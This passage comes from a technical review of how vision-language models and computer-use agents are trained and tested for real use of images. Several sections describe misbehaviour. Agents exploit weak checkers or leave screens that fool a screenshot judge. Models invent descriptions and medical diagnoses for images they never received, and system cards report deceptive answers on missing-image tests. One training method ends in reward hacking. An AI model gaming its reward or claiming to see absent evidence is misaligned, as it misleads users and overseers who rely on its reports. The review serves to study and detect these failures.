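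Scrubbing adds little computation, but it requires a task label for every demonstration and a suitable value of w for each policy. Gerigk and colleagues chose w partly by how well it worked in the swapped condition, which developers could not do without already knowing the shortcut. The experiments involved only two tasks at a time. With hundreds of tasks, some of the features that identify a task, such as the shape of a drawer handle, may also be needed to do it.

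### Accidents of the screen

Computer-use agents receive an instruction and screenshots, and respond with clicks, typing and scrolling. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys how developers train them. Many agents first imitate recorded sessions and then continue with reinforcement learning, often with a single reward at the end of a task of 50 to 200 steps.

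Recorded sessions capture particular versions of an interface. If the Save button is always in the top right corner, an agent can learn to click there without reading the label. A software update, redesign or different window size then moves the button, much as Zhou and colleagues moved the salad dressing. Developers could test for this by changing the layout while keeping the task the same.

Small errors are more serious in long tasks. If an agent that imitates people makes an error with probability ε at each of H steps, it makes about εH errors as long as it stays on familiar screens. But one wrong click can open a screen missing from its training recordings, and more errors may follow. In the worst case, the number of errors grows with εH². With ε = 0.01 and H = 50, εH is 0.5 and εH² is 25.

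The program that checks the result can also introduce accidents. It may inspect a web address, a form, a file or a database after the agent stops. Suppose the task is to change a date in a spreadsheet, and the program checks only the saved file. An agent with access to a command line could edit the file with a short script, without viewing the spreadsheet on screen. A user may be happy with that, and developers build some agents to choose between clicks and direct commands. But success would then be weak evidence that the agent can use software that has only a graphical interface.

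The check can also be wrong. If it covers only the date cell, it will reward an agent that changed the date but also deleted the next row. If it requires one exact file name, it may reject a correct result. Hu and colleagues recommend treating such rules as approximations that an agent may exploit.

An accurate check of whether an action succeeded can still give an agent little to learn from. A click one pixel outside a button normally gets the same zero reward as a click on the far side of the screen. Some developers therefore give partial credit for clicks near the target. This helps an inexperienced agent learn, but it also rewards clicks that miss the button and do nothing.

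### Success judged from a screenshot

Many desktop programs give a checker no convenient way to read their state. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) instead used a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-7B, to classify a task as finished or unfinished from the instruction and the final screenshot. The agent, UI-TARS, received a reward of 1 if the task was classified as finished and 0 otherwise. Sumyk and Kosovan trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which compares each result with a learned estimate of the expected reward, whereas GRPO compares it with a group average.

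A final screenshot can be misleading. Suppose the agent has to turn on a setting and save the change. If it turns the setting on but never saves, the screenshot may look right, and the judge may accept the attempt. Training then reinforces all of it, including the decision to stop before saving.

Sumyk and Kosovan try to correct for such mistakes statistically. Let f be the judge's false positive rate, the share of failed attempts that it accepts. Let m be its false negative rate, the share of successful attempts that it rejects. If r is 1 for true success and 0 for failure, the judge's average verdict is

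f + (1 − f − m) r

Solving for r gives a corrected reward for each verdict j:

corrected reward = (j − f) / (1 − f − m)

With f = 0.2 and m = 0.1, an accepted attempt earns 1.14 and a rejected one earns −0.29. Successful attempts then average 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29, which is 1, and failed attempts average 0. The method works only if 1 − f − m is above zero, meaning the judge does better than chance.

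To estimate f and m, Sumyk and Kosovan wrote 60 tasks for each of 42 applications on each of macOS, Windows and Linux, 7,560 in all. They set aside a third of these and compared the judge's verdicts with human labels. They trained the agent on the rest and on tasks from three other datasets, then tested it on separate benchmarks. The table gives success rates.

| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
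|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| One agent for all systems, raw reward | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| One agent for all systems, corrected reward | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| One agent per system, raw reward | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| One agent per system, corrected reward | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

Sumyk and Kosovan report that, with separate agents on each system, correction improved success by an average of 5.1 points over raw rewards. For the single agent, the average gain was only 1.6 points. The table has one result per setting and no margins of error, so some of these differences could be ordinary variation between training runs.

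There is also a theoretical reason to be cautious about the gain. If f and m are fixed, the correction subtracts the same number from every reward and divides by another. This does not change which behaviour has the highest average reward, but it can still affect training. Dividing by 0.7 makes each reward difference larger, which may act like a higher learning rate. Rejected attempts also receive a negative reward instead of zero, and because the method discounts later rewards, a slow failure is penalised less than a quick one. These effects may explain some of the gain, but they do not make the judge harder to fool.

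The serious problem arises when some behaviours fool the judge more often than others. Suppose a careful agent completes 40% of its tasks, and the judge accepts 90% of its successes and 5% of its failures, giving an average raw reward of 0.39. Another agent completes only 20% of its tasks but leaves screens that look like success, so the judge accepts half of its failures as well as 90% of its successes. Its average raw reward is 0.58. Correcting both rewards with a false-positive rate of f = 0.2 and a false-negative rate of m = 0.1 gives 0.27 and 0.54, so the worse agent still earns more. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that the judge's error rates may change as the agent learns, and suggest estimating them separately for different types of task. That would help only if the misleading attempts were concentrated in particular types.

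Several methods in the survey by Hu and colleagues try to prevent false positives instead. ZeroGUI runs the judge several times and accepts an attempt only if every verdict is positive. If the errors were independent, three votes would cut a false positive rate of 20% to 0.8%, while a judge that recognises 90% of successes in a single vote would still accept 73% of them. But the votes use the same screenshots, so if no screenshot shows whether the agent saved the setting, all three verdicts can be wrong.

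ProRe has a second agent gather new evidence by inspecting the live environment, for instance by reopening the settings page. This can catch a change that the first agent never saved, but it adds steps to every evaluation. SmartSnap trains the agent to collect its own evidence for the judge, which reduces the work of evaluation but lets the agent choose what the judge sees. WebRL retrains its reward model on the agent's recent attempts so that the model can learn to recognise new exploits. Hu and colleagues still regard keeping a judge reliable through long training as an unsolved problem.

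## How the failure is detected

Most of the experiments so far exposed a shortcut by changing one thing, such as the image, the training data or the setting, and checking whether the score changed as it should. The simplest is the blind test, which repeats the same questions without the images. Any remaining accuracy must come from something other than the images, such as the wording of the question, general knowledge or luck.

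### Correcting a blind test for chance

Luck matters because many benchmarks are multiple choice. Ye and colleagues correct for it with a measure they call chance-corrected blind retention:

ρ = (accuracy without images − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance)

Chance is the average of 1/k over questions with k options, and zero for free-form answers. ρ is 0 if the model does no better than chance without the images, and 1 if removing them doesn't lower its accuracy. The table gives the results for an untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on BLINK, a visual perception benchmark, and on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse.

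| Benchmark | With images | Without images | Chance | Raw ratio | Corrected (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 0.493 | 0.409 | 0.377 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MathVerse | 0.465 | 0.394 | 0.260 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The raw ratios are similar for the two benchmarks, but after correction, the model without images keeps about a quarter of its above-chance accuracy on BLINK and two thirds on MathVerse. (The rounded accuracies in the table give 0.28 and 0.65.) The corrected ratio is less stable than the raw one. On BLINK, the model with images is only 11.6 points above chance, so a one-point error in blind accuracy changes ρ by about 0.09.

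Random guessing is also a weak baseline when some answers are more common than others. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that LLaVA, an open vision-language model, answered 94% of 300 yes/no questions correctly with images and 50% without them. Without images, it always answered "no", which was correct for half the questions, so ρ is 0. If "no" had been correct for 70% of them, always answering "no" would have given a ρ of 0.45 without any knowledge of the subject.

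Blacking out part of each image had a similar effect on LLaVA. Accuracy on questions whose answer was "yes" fell from 92% to 78% and 61% at the two strengths tested, while accuracy on the other questions stayed at 95% or higher. Damaging an image can therefore make a model say "no" more often, in addition to removing evidence.

An average can hide large differences between question types. *Free the Language Model From the Vision Encoder* (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model three-option questions about scenes without showing it the scenes. The model got 28% of the counting questions right, slightly below chance, but 60% of the "path-object" questions.

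Benchmarks can mostly avoid questions that models can answer from the text alone. The one in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) has no sizable group of such questions, and supplying the images raised accuracy by an average of 16 to 45 percentage points, depending on the model. On one type of question, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 56.8% to 6.1% without the images.

A low ρ still shows only that the model needs the image at test, as the models trained on gray canvases did.

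### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

A model without an image can decline to answer, guess openly, or behave as though it had seen the image. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, call the last a mirage. They wrote 200 questions about images, such as which type of fracture an X-ray shows, and sent them to models without the images. Every frontier model they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details in more than 60% of cases on average. With extra instructions of the kind evaluators often use, most models did so 90 to 100% of the time.

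The researchers asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. Its invented diagnoses of disease outnumbered normal findings and refusals combined, and the frequent ones included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If an upload fails without anyone noticing, a user could receive such a diagnosis.

Asadi and colleagues then ran blind tests of four frontier models on six benchmarks. The models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average, and the averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%. These ratios are not corrected for guessing, and one benchmark, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions, which random guessing would get right half the time.

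For three of the benchmarks, the researchers also report how many questions each of three models answered correctly without images. The next table shows ρ calculated from those counts, with chance accuracy set at 20% for MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, which have five options per question, and 25% for MMMU-Pro, which has four.

| Model | Benchmark | With images | Without images | Raw ratio | Corrected (ρ) |
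|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | MicroVQA | 61.5% | 43.8% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.1 | MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5% | 43.9% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.1 | MMMU-Pro | 76.0% | 47.9% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | MicroVQA | 63.5% | 44.9% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | 65.9% | 49.2% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | MMMU-Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | MicroVQA | 68.8% | 32.1% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
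| Gemini-3-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | 77.8% | 37.9% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | MMMU-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 0.55 | 0.35 |

Without images, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro keep roughly half of their above-chance accuracy, which is a lot for tests of vision, while Gemini-3-Pro keeps much less. Asadi and colleagues say that accuracy without images was always greater than the accuracy images added, but this does not match their own counts for Gemini-3-Pro. On MicroVQA it scored 32.1% without images, and images added 36.7 points. The counts may come from a separate run.

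ReXVQA is a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. A text-only model with 3 billion parameters was trained on its roughly 573,000 public training questions, with the images removed. On the held-out test, this model ranked first, ahead of all the frontier models, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

This estimates B, the best score reachable without the image, and shows that B is very high for ReXVQA. It does not show how the other models reached their lower scores, since they may not have learned the same patterns. The radiologists also had not studied half a million questions from the same source.

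The wording of a blind test also affects its result. GPT-5.1 scored lower when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when the prompt did not mention the missing image. On MMMU-Pro, it scored lower with the request to guess in 23 of 30 subjects and higher in five. Asadi and colleagues infer that a model answering as though it can see the image draws on hidden patterns that it does not use when asked to guess. The model might also just put less effort into a guess. Either way, asking for a guess can make a benchmark look more dependent on images than it is.

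Refusals can make blind tests, which remove the image, overstate how much a model depends on images. A model that declines whenever the image is missing has zero blind accuracy, so it seems to depend entirely on images, even if it answers mostly from the text when an image is there. Blind tests should therefore report refusals separately from wrong answers.

### Removing the questions that models answer blind

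Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean, which tests each model without images and removes every question that any of them answers correctly. With the three models in the table, B-Clean left 240 of 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro, or about a quarter of each.

Luck probably accounts for many of the removals. If three models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of questions with five options, and on 58% of questions with four. Real models often give the same wrong answer, so luck removes fewer questions than this, but the number still rises with each model added.

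The filter's results depend on which models are used. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) found that 46.1% of their questions were answered correctly without the image by at least one of five models. Leaving out one model at a time lowered that share to between 38.3% and 45.6%. MMMU-Pro's creators had already removed questions that text-only models could solve, yet newer models still answer nearly half of the benchmark without the images.

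Scores on a filtered benchmark can also be misleadingly low. After filtering, GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random picking. The filter keeps only questions that the models answered incorrectly without seeing the image, so a model that cannot read the image and falls back on the same answer is always wrong.

B-Clean also discards questions on which the image seems to help. GPT-5.1 answered about 641 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions correctly with images, and the filter kept about 37 of those. GPT-5.1 had answered at most 456 of the other 604 correctly without images. So the filter removed at least 148 questions that GPT-5.1 got right only with the image, because another model had answered them correctly without it. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs.

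Asadi and colleagues take the change in model order on two of the three benchmarks as a sign that reliance on text had distorted the original rankings. The evidence for this is thin. Gemini-3-Pro stayed first on all three, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places on two. After filtering, those two were about five questions apart on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM, which could easily be chance. A better filter might test each question several times with the options reordered, and remove only those that a model answers correctly every time.

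A more basic objection is that answering from knowledge is not always a fault. A medical question may give the patient's age, symptoms and history, and a good doctor would use them before looking at the scan. The problem arises when developers count such an answer as evidence of vision, or when the model supports it with a description of a scan it never received. Asadi and colleagues accept that models do use images, and they present B-Clean only as a way to compare the models used in the filtering. They do expect a model with no image to ask for one.

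### Missing images in developers' own tests

OpenAI has tested for this by removing all the charts from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, and measuring how often a model's response was deceptive. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a rate of 87% for o3 and 9% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks with missing inputs, such as images, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them.

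The improvement may not extend far beyond such tasks, since Asadi and colleagues later found a rate above 60% for GPT-5 on their own questions. The figures are not directly comparable because the two tests use different questions and define failure differently.

Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported much higher rates. This time it separated prompts with strict output requirements, such as returning only an integer, from more lenient ones.

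| Model | Strict output | Lenient output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8% | 54% |

OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2 prioritized the required format over reporting that the image was missing. This fits the large gap between its two rates, but the rate on lenient prompts also rose by 20 points, so the format is only part of the reason. Other tests could have the same problem, because a model told to answer only with a number can't report a missing image without breaking the format.

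Later system cards include less about missing images. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covers deception in conversations that resemble real use and gives no separate figure for the missing-image test. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes, under *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a test of 500 prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders. This test is broader than OpenAI's because the attachments need not be images.

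A missing-image test measures whether a model notices and admits that it has no image to rely on, but not how it uses an image that is there. A model could pass by checking whether a file is attached, and still answer from the wording of the question even when one is.

### Showing the wrong image

A wrong image is harder to notice than a missing one. Ahmed and colleagues pair each question with the right image, a black image, a wrong image from the same domain, and a wrong image from another domain. For a question about a chest X-ray, the wrong images might be another patient's X-ray and a photographed receipt. Across ten open models, the mirage rate on the three invalid inputs ranged from 45% to 88% before any extra training.

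A judge that sees only the question and the response can mistake a correct description of a receipt in the image for an invention. Ahmed and colleagues therefore give their judge, a language model, a caption of each image. They checked its verdicts against 420 human labels, but people found some of these cases difficult too. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 cases with a wrong image from the same domain, compared with 13 of 140 with a black image.

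One difficulty is that a wrong image can support the question by chance, which also affected the comparison of medical models. Ahmed and colleagues found only two plausible cases of this among 3,000 pairs in their training data.

Looking only at the final answer can miss smaller effects. Ahmed and colleagues define a model's grounding as the average difference between its answer probabilities with the right image and with another image drawn for the same question. If v is the right image and v′ the other one, the difference for one question is

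Σ over answers a of p(a | q, v) × log [ p(a | q, v) / p(a | q, v′) ]

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 80% with the right image and 50% with the other. The difference is 0.8 × log(1.6) + 0.2 × log(0.4), or about 0.19. It is zero only if the probabilities do not change. A positive value shows that the image has an effect, but the effect could be harmful. For example, an unfamiliar scan that merely confuses the model would also produce a positive value.

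### Pairs that a text rule cannot solve

With counterfactual pairs, testers know how the answer should change as well as whether it does. The question stays the same, one visual fact changes, and the model must get both versions right. For N pairs with members a and b, let C be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

pair accuracy = (1/N) × Σ C(a) C(b)

A model that always gives the same answer to both images in a pair scores zero. The pair's score is the product of the scores on the two images, and no answer is acceptable for both, so at least one factor is 0. Under ordinary accuracy, a model that answers "yes" to everything gets half of a balanced set right.

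The proof assumes that the model always picks its most probable answer. If it samples its answers instead, it can solve a pair by luck. Suppose it ignores the image and answers a correctly with probability p and b correctly with probability s. It solves the pair with probability ps, which is at most 1/4 because p + s cannot exceed 1. The checker also has to reject responses that give both answers.

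When Ye and colleagues removed the images, Gemma-3 kept most of its accuracy on ordinary free-form questions and InternVL3-9B kept about half, but both scored exactly zero on the named-point pairs. Any model that always picks its most probable answer would score zero on these pairs without images, so the zeros show that the pairs work as intended, but not how much visual ability either model has.

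A model can look at every image and still have a pair accuracy of about 45%. If it reads each image correctly two thirds of the time and its errors are independent, it solves about 44% of pairs. A low score can therefore come from misreading images or from a different weakness, such as the missing minus signs in the coordinate experiment, so pair accuracy does not measure how often a model looks at the image.

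High scores can be misleading if editing an image leaves a trace. For example, a model may learn that slightly blurred images come from the edited half of a set, where the answer is usually "no". Its answers then depend on the image but not on the fact being tested. Ye and colleagues guarded against this on their 20-point plots by checking that simple classifiers could not tell the two versions apart.

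Sorting errors by type also helps. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) counts wrong answers that match common expectations separately from other mistakes. If a picture shows a blue banana, "yellow" is the expected answer and "green" is probably a misreading. Showing models the original image beside the altered one often raised accuracy but did not reliably stop them from giving the expected answer.

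Paired items can also show which of two sources a model relies on. In *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026), the image supports answer A and the document supports answer B in one item, and the other item reverses this. A model that relies on the image answers A and then B, while one that relies on the document answers B and then A. A model biased toward A answers A both times, but on the first item alone it would appear to rely on the image.

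### Attention and internal activations

All of these tests compare inputs with answers, but researchers have also looked inside models for signs of image use, most often in the attention weights. These are easy to record but hard to interpret. A low share of attention on the image may only mean that the text is long, as with the reasoning models that Tian and colleagues studied. A high share doesn't guarantee that the image affects the answer, because the vectors that the model reads from the image may be nearly the same for every picture.

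Activation patching tests more directly whether a model's internal activations influence its answer. Suppose a picture shows a cup to the left of a plate, and the model answers "left". Researchers run the model on a mirrored version, copy its activations at one layer, and insert them into a new run on the original picture. If the answer changes to "right", those activations carried information that the answer depended on.

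*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses mirrored photographs but keeps only the pairs for which the model answers correctly both ways. This avoids confusing a failure to transfer information with an ordinary mistake. The results therefore describe how visual information travels when the model succeeds, and may not explain cases where it doesn't use the image.

Another approach is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect mirages from the model's activations. Training requires labelled examples, but nobody can directly observe whether a response to a real image is a mirage, so *Mirage Probes* (2026) derives the labels by comparing the model's responses with and without the image. These labels can be wrong when the model used the image to answer correctly but would have given the same answer without it. The probe may also learn mainly which topics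 tend to produce mirages, rather than how the model used a particular image. Testing it on new topics would help show which it has learned.

Some detectors use a second model. Ahmed and colleagues describe one by Miah and colleagues that uses a frozen copy of CLIP to measure how well the image and question match, and combines this with the model's own assessment and a check for blank images. Such a detector can catch a misplaced scan, but it can miss cases where the image matches the question and still has no effect on the answer.

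Editing a model's internals can correct some of its answers, but the corrections don't necessarily depend on the image. *The Cost of Language* (2026) examined 79 such corrections by giving the questions to two Gemini models. The stronger one agreed with the corrected answer 93.7% of the time with the image and 48.1% without it. However, the two conditions also had different reasoning settings and output limits, and the 79 cases were chosen because the corrections were right. A separate comparison on 771 questions found a gain of 2.4 points with the image and 0.6 with a blank one, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.16).

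Internal measures are more useful for deciding what to investigate than for establishing whether a model used an image. Their results are more convincing if the model's answers also change to match changes in the image.

### Matching the test to the suspicion

The table includes tests from earlier sections, such as frame shuffling and Shortcut-Failure Degradation.

| Suspicion | Test | Result that supports it | Typical false alarm |
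|---|---|---|---|
| The model guesses from the wording | Blind test with chance correction | Accuracy stays well above chance without images | The text properly answers the question, as a patient's history may |
| The model ignores a visual fact | Counterfactual pairs | The answer stays the same when the fact changes | The model looks but cannot make out the detail |
| The model learned without images | Blind training, then a test with real images | The blind-trained copy recovers most of the gain | The ordinary copy learned from the images and reached a similar score by another route |
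| A reward model relies on wording | Shortcut-Failure Degradation | Accuracy is much lower on pairs that a text-only copy gets wrong | Those pairs are hard for any model |
| A video model ignores the order of events | Frame shuffling | Answers survive the shuffle | The question does not depend on order |
| The checker is flawed | Independent grading of responses whose reward rose (newly rewarded failure rate) | Many of these responses are bad | The responses were just as bad before training |
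| The model relies on an environment artifact | The same task with a new layout, object position or background | Success collapses and the model acts as it did in the old setting | The change makes the task itself harder, as a new camera angle may |

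## What reduces the mismatch

Developers can change the tasks so that a model has to use the evidence to score well, or change the reward so that using the evidence earns extra reward. Of the methods described earlier, Perturbot's edited robot recordings change the tasks. Reweighting preference pairs works similarly because it emphasises pairs where the wording alone does not show which response is preferred. The frame-shuffling penalty, VAPO's perception checks and ArtifactReward change the reward, while mDPO adds a comparison between images to the loss.

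So far, the evidence for changing the tasks is stronger, but it comes mostly from artificial settings.

### Questions that only the picture answers

Ye and colleagues kept GRPO and its reward for correctness and format, but built new training questions designed to be impossible for a model to answer without the picture and sometimes answerable with it. In the terms used earlier, B should be close to zero, and the chance p of a right answer should be neither 0 nor 1.

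A program drew plots of labelled points and computed the answers. The example in the first section asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point, so the model has to compare the points' heights, identify K8 as the lowest and read its x-coordinate, −1. In the second plot, K8 has moved from (−1, −1) to (6, −1), so the answer to the same question is 6.

Unlike the plot-reading tasks described earlier, these questions do not name or mark the point. In other pairs of plots, the change makes a different point the lowest, or alters the picture without affecting the answer.

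Each of 720 scenes had two plots and two questions, one about a coordinate and one about the point's label, which gave 2,880 training prompts. On 92.9% of these prompts, the untrained 7B model both did better with the plot than without it and gave a mix of right and wrong answers with it.

Training used plots with 8 or 12 points, and the main test used new plots with 20 points. The 7B model's accuracy on the test rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 training steps and to 87.5% after 100. When the researchers replaced the test plots with gray canvases, accuracy fell to zero.

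Training on gray canvases produced almost none of the gain, even when the test used real plots. After 30 steps, models trained on real plots scored an average of 35.4 points higher than those trained on gray canvases, across four random seeds. On Geometry3K, gray-canvas training had recovered 78% of the gain for a model of the same size. The failure here is unsurprising because the untrained model got only 0.3% of its answers right without the plot, which left almost no correct answers to reinforce. The result still shows that the gain did not come from learning the answer format or the usual answers.

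A further comparison gives clearer evidence about shortcuts because the model still received every plot. The researchers added a caption to each training prompt from which the model could read the answer. By step 30, the model got 97 to 99% of its training answers right, much as it had without captions. But its accuracy on the 20-point plots rose by only 12.0 percentage points, compared with 32.3 when it trained on the plots alone. Captions for the 20-point plots did not contain enough information to answer the questions, and supplying them at test raised accuracy to at most 65.5%. Since the images and the reward were the same with and without captions, being able to read the answer from the caption must have reduced what the model learned from the plots.

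The training reward was a poor guide to when the model had finished learning. It passed 0.97 out of 1 by step 13, but accuracy on separate plots with 12 and 20 points kept rising until about step 75. Stopping training when the reward levelled off would have missed part of that gain.

### How far the skill carries over

The new skill helped with closely related tasks. On the older set of paired plots in which the question names a point, the 7B model's score rose from 76.8% to 94.8%. Training on Geometry3K diagrams had added only 3.5 points. On marked plots and tables drawn in other formats, training on the constructed questions changed scores by at most 5.3 points.

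Because the image encoder stayed fixed, this kind of training may not help when the encoder misses the relevant detail, such as a faint fracture in a scan. The experiments used only synthetic coordinate plots and two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. Whether the approach works on photographs is unknown, and applying it to them would be harder because photographs don't come with a complete list of their contents.

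Training only on constructed questions also has a drawback. Ye and colleagues trained the 7B model on different mixtures of constructed questions and ordinary ones from ViRL39K, using 7,200 prompts each time. The table shows the results after 30 steps.

| Share of constructed questions | Gain on 20-point plots | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | | 50.9% |
| None | −1.0 | 54.8% |
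| One third | +27.5 | 51.9% |
| All | +33.0 | 41.9% |

When one third of the training questions were constructed, the model achieved 83% of the gain on plots. Its accuracy on ordinary questions was about the same as the untrained model's and roughly three points lower than with training on ordinary questions alone. When all the training questions were constructed, accuracy on ordinary questions fell nine points below the untrained model's. Most of that loss was on multiple-choice questions. The constructed questions ask for a number or a label, so the model may have become worse at choosing an option without losing the underlying skills.

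The model trained on the mixture also scored higher than the one trained on constructed questions alone (74.5% against 67.5%) when both had seen 2,400 constructed prompts. But it had trained for 30 steps and the other for only 10, so the extra updates may explain the difference. Each mixture had a single run.

### Rewarding a useful description

Developers can change the reward and keep their existing questions. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes Vision-SR1, which rewards a model for describing the image well enough to answer the question from the description alone.

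The model is first given the image and the question, and writes a description of the image, its reasoning and an answer. A correct answer earns one point. The same model then answers again using only the question and the description. If this second answer is correct, the description earns another point. The model also gets a smaller reward for following the required format.

Suppose a question asks how much sales rose between two years. The description "40 in the first year, 55 in the second" contains enough to calculate 15, so it earns the extra point. The description "A bar chart of yearly sales" doesn't earn it, even if the first answer was correct, because it leaves out the sales figures.

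Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL models on about 9,000 examples of this format and then trained them on about 47,000 questions. The 7B model averaged 58.8% on eight benchmarks, compared with 57.7% for a version trained without the reward for descriptions. The 3B model averaged 52.9% with the reward and 51.5% without it. These gains are small, and with only one run per version, it is unclear how much the scores would vary between runs.

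To test whether the models relied less on text, the researchers measured the share of all questions that the model answered correctly but that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash could not answer from the model's description. With the reward, the 7B model's reported average fell from 7.9% to 6.7%. Almost all of the drop came from one mathematics benchmark, MathVerse, where the rate fell from 15.5% to 4.7%. The rate rose on four of the other seven benchmarks.

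The 3B result is harder to trust. The reported average falls from 7.6% to 5.6% with the reward, but the eight rates listed for each version average about 5.7% without it and 5.8% with it. The measure can also count good visual reasoning as a shortcut, since a model may read a detail correctly but leave it out of the description.

A model could earn the reward for descriptions without describing the image well. It could solve the problem first and put the answer in the description, or describe almost nothing when the question can be answered from its wording. If the model gets a question right 40% of the time without the image, even an empty description earns an average of 0.4 points. Developers could subtract this success rate without the image from the reward and reject descriptions that state the answer.

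Using one model as both writer and reader creates another risk. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that when a model and its evaluator adapt to each other, they can develop shared blind spots instead of correcting them. In Vision-SR1, the model could come to write descriptions that only it can interpret, or make the same false assumption when writing a description and when reading it. Having a different model read some of the descriptions would help detect these problems.

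### Comparing intact and masked images

Perception-aware policy optimization (PAPO) rewards responses whose probability changes when the model can see less of the image, and it does not require a description of the image. In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) developed it after they examined 200 mistakes by a model trained with GRPO and attributed 67% of them to misreading the image.

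The model writes its responses with the intact image v, and the usual program scores them. The method then hides a large part of the image, typically 60% of its patches, and calculates how likely the model would have been to write the same tokens with the masked image v′. For an output o, the comparison uses

r = π(o | v, q) / π(o | v′, q)

and adds γ(r − log r − 1) to the training objective, where γ sets the strength of the bonus. If masking leaves the probability unchanged, r is 1 and the bonus is zero. If a token has a probability of 0.6 with the intact image and 0.3 with the masked one, r is 2 and the expression in brackets is 0.31.

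The bonus does not depend on whether the answer is correct. A misread value still depends on the image, so it can earn the same bonus as a correctly read one. The expression also rises when r falls below 1, so the model can earn a bonus for tokens that become more likely when the image is masked. The ordinary reward for correct answers has to counteract both effects.

With GRPO, PAPO raised the average score across nine tests from 47.9% to 49.9% for the 3B model and from 58.8% to 61.7% for the 7B model. About 60% of the 7B model's gain came from the counting test, where its score rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. Its scores on the other eight tests improved by an average of 1.3 points. PAPO also reduced perception errors by 30.5%.

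The largest reported relative gain, 17.5%, is over a 7B model trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. That model collapsed late in training, so the gain combines the benefit of using images with the benefit of avoiding the collapse.

PAPO's bonus can itself cause a collapse. With γ set to 0.04, the 3B model averaged 34.4%, compared with 47.9% under ordinary GRPO. The 7B model collapsed at a γ of only 0.02 and put unrelated words into its reasoning, an extreme case of reward hacking.

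Wang and colleagues added two penalties, one for the intact image and one for the masked image, that discourage the model from spreading probability over many tokens. With γ at 0.02, the penalties prevented the collapse at 7B and produced the 61.7% average, but with γ at 0.04 the model still collapsed.

As with mDPO's crops, a model might learn to recognise the masks and lower the probability of any detailed response to a masked image. Completely black images are especially easy to recognise, and PAPO did worse with them than with partial masks. Testing on counterfactual pairs with no masks would show whether the model's responses follow the relevant facts.

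### Checking perception before reasoning

*Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduces PEARL, a method in which the model answers simple questions about an image before being trained on the main problem. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 writes a checklist of these questions for each training problem, using the problem's image, question and correct answer. The checklist for a geometry problem might include questions about which side carries a label or how many triangles the diagram contains.

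During training, the model answers the whole checklist five times without writing out any reasoning, and a program marks the answers. If all of them are wrong, training skips the main problem. Otherwise the model writes five solutions to the problem, and GRPO calculates their values as usual. PEARL multiplies those values by

min(average checklist score, 0.5)

and also trains the model on the checklist itself, with a weight of 0.1.

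With four questions and five attempts at each, one correct answer out of 20 is enough to open the gate. It gives an average of 0.05, which lets training on the main problem continue, though at only a tenth of the maximum weight. The weight reaches its maximum once the model gets half the answers right, so a model that misreads half of the checklist learns from the main problem as strongly as one that makes no mistakes.

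PEARL also runs the check in responses separate from the solutions, so it applies the same weight to all five solutions to a problem. The checklist can lower that weight when the model perceives the image poorly, but it cannot identify which solutions used the image.

Despite these limits, PEARL did better on average than the other methods Zhang and colleagues compared. The table gives averages over six reasoning benchmarks.

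| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 31.8 | 40.1 |
| GRPO | 34.8 | 44.2 |
| Vision-SR1 | 37.2 | 42.1 |
| PAPO with GRPO | 36.0 | 45.8 |
| PAPO with DAPO | 39.2 | 44.4 |
| PEARL | 39.8 | 47.9 |

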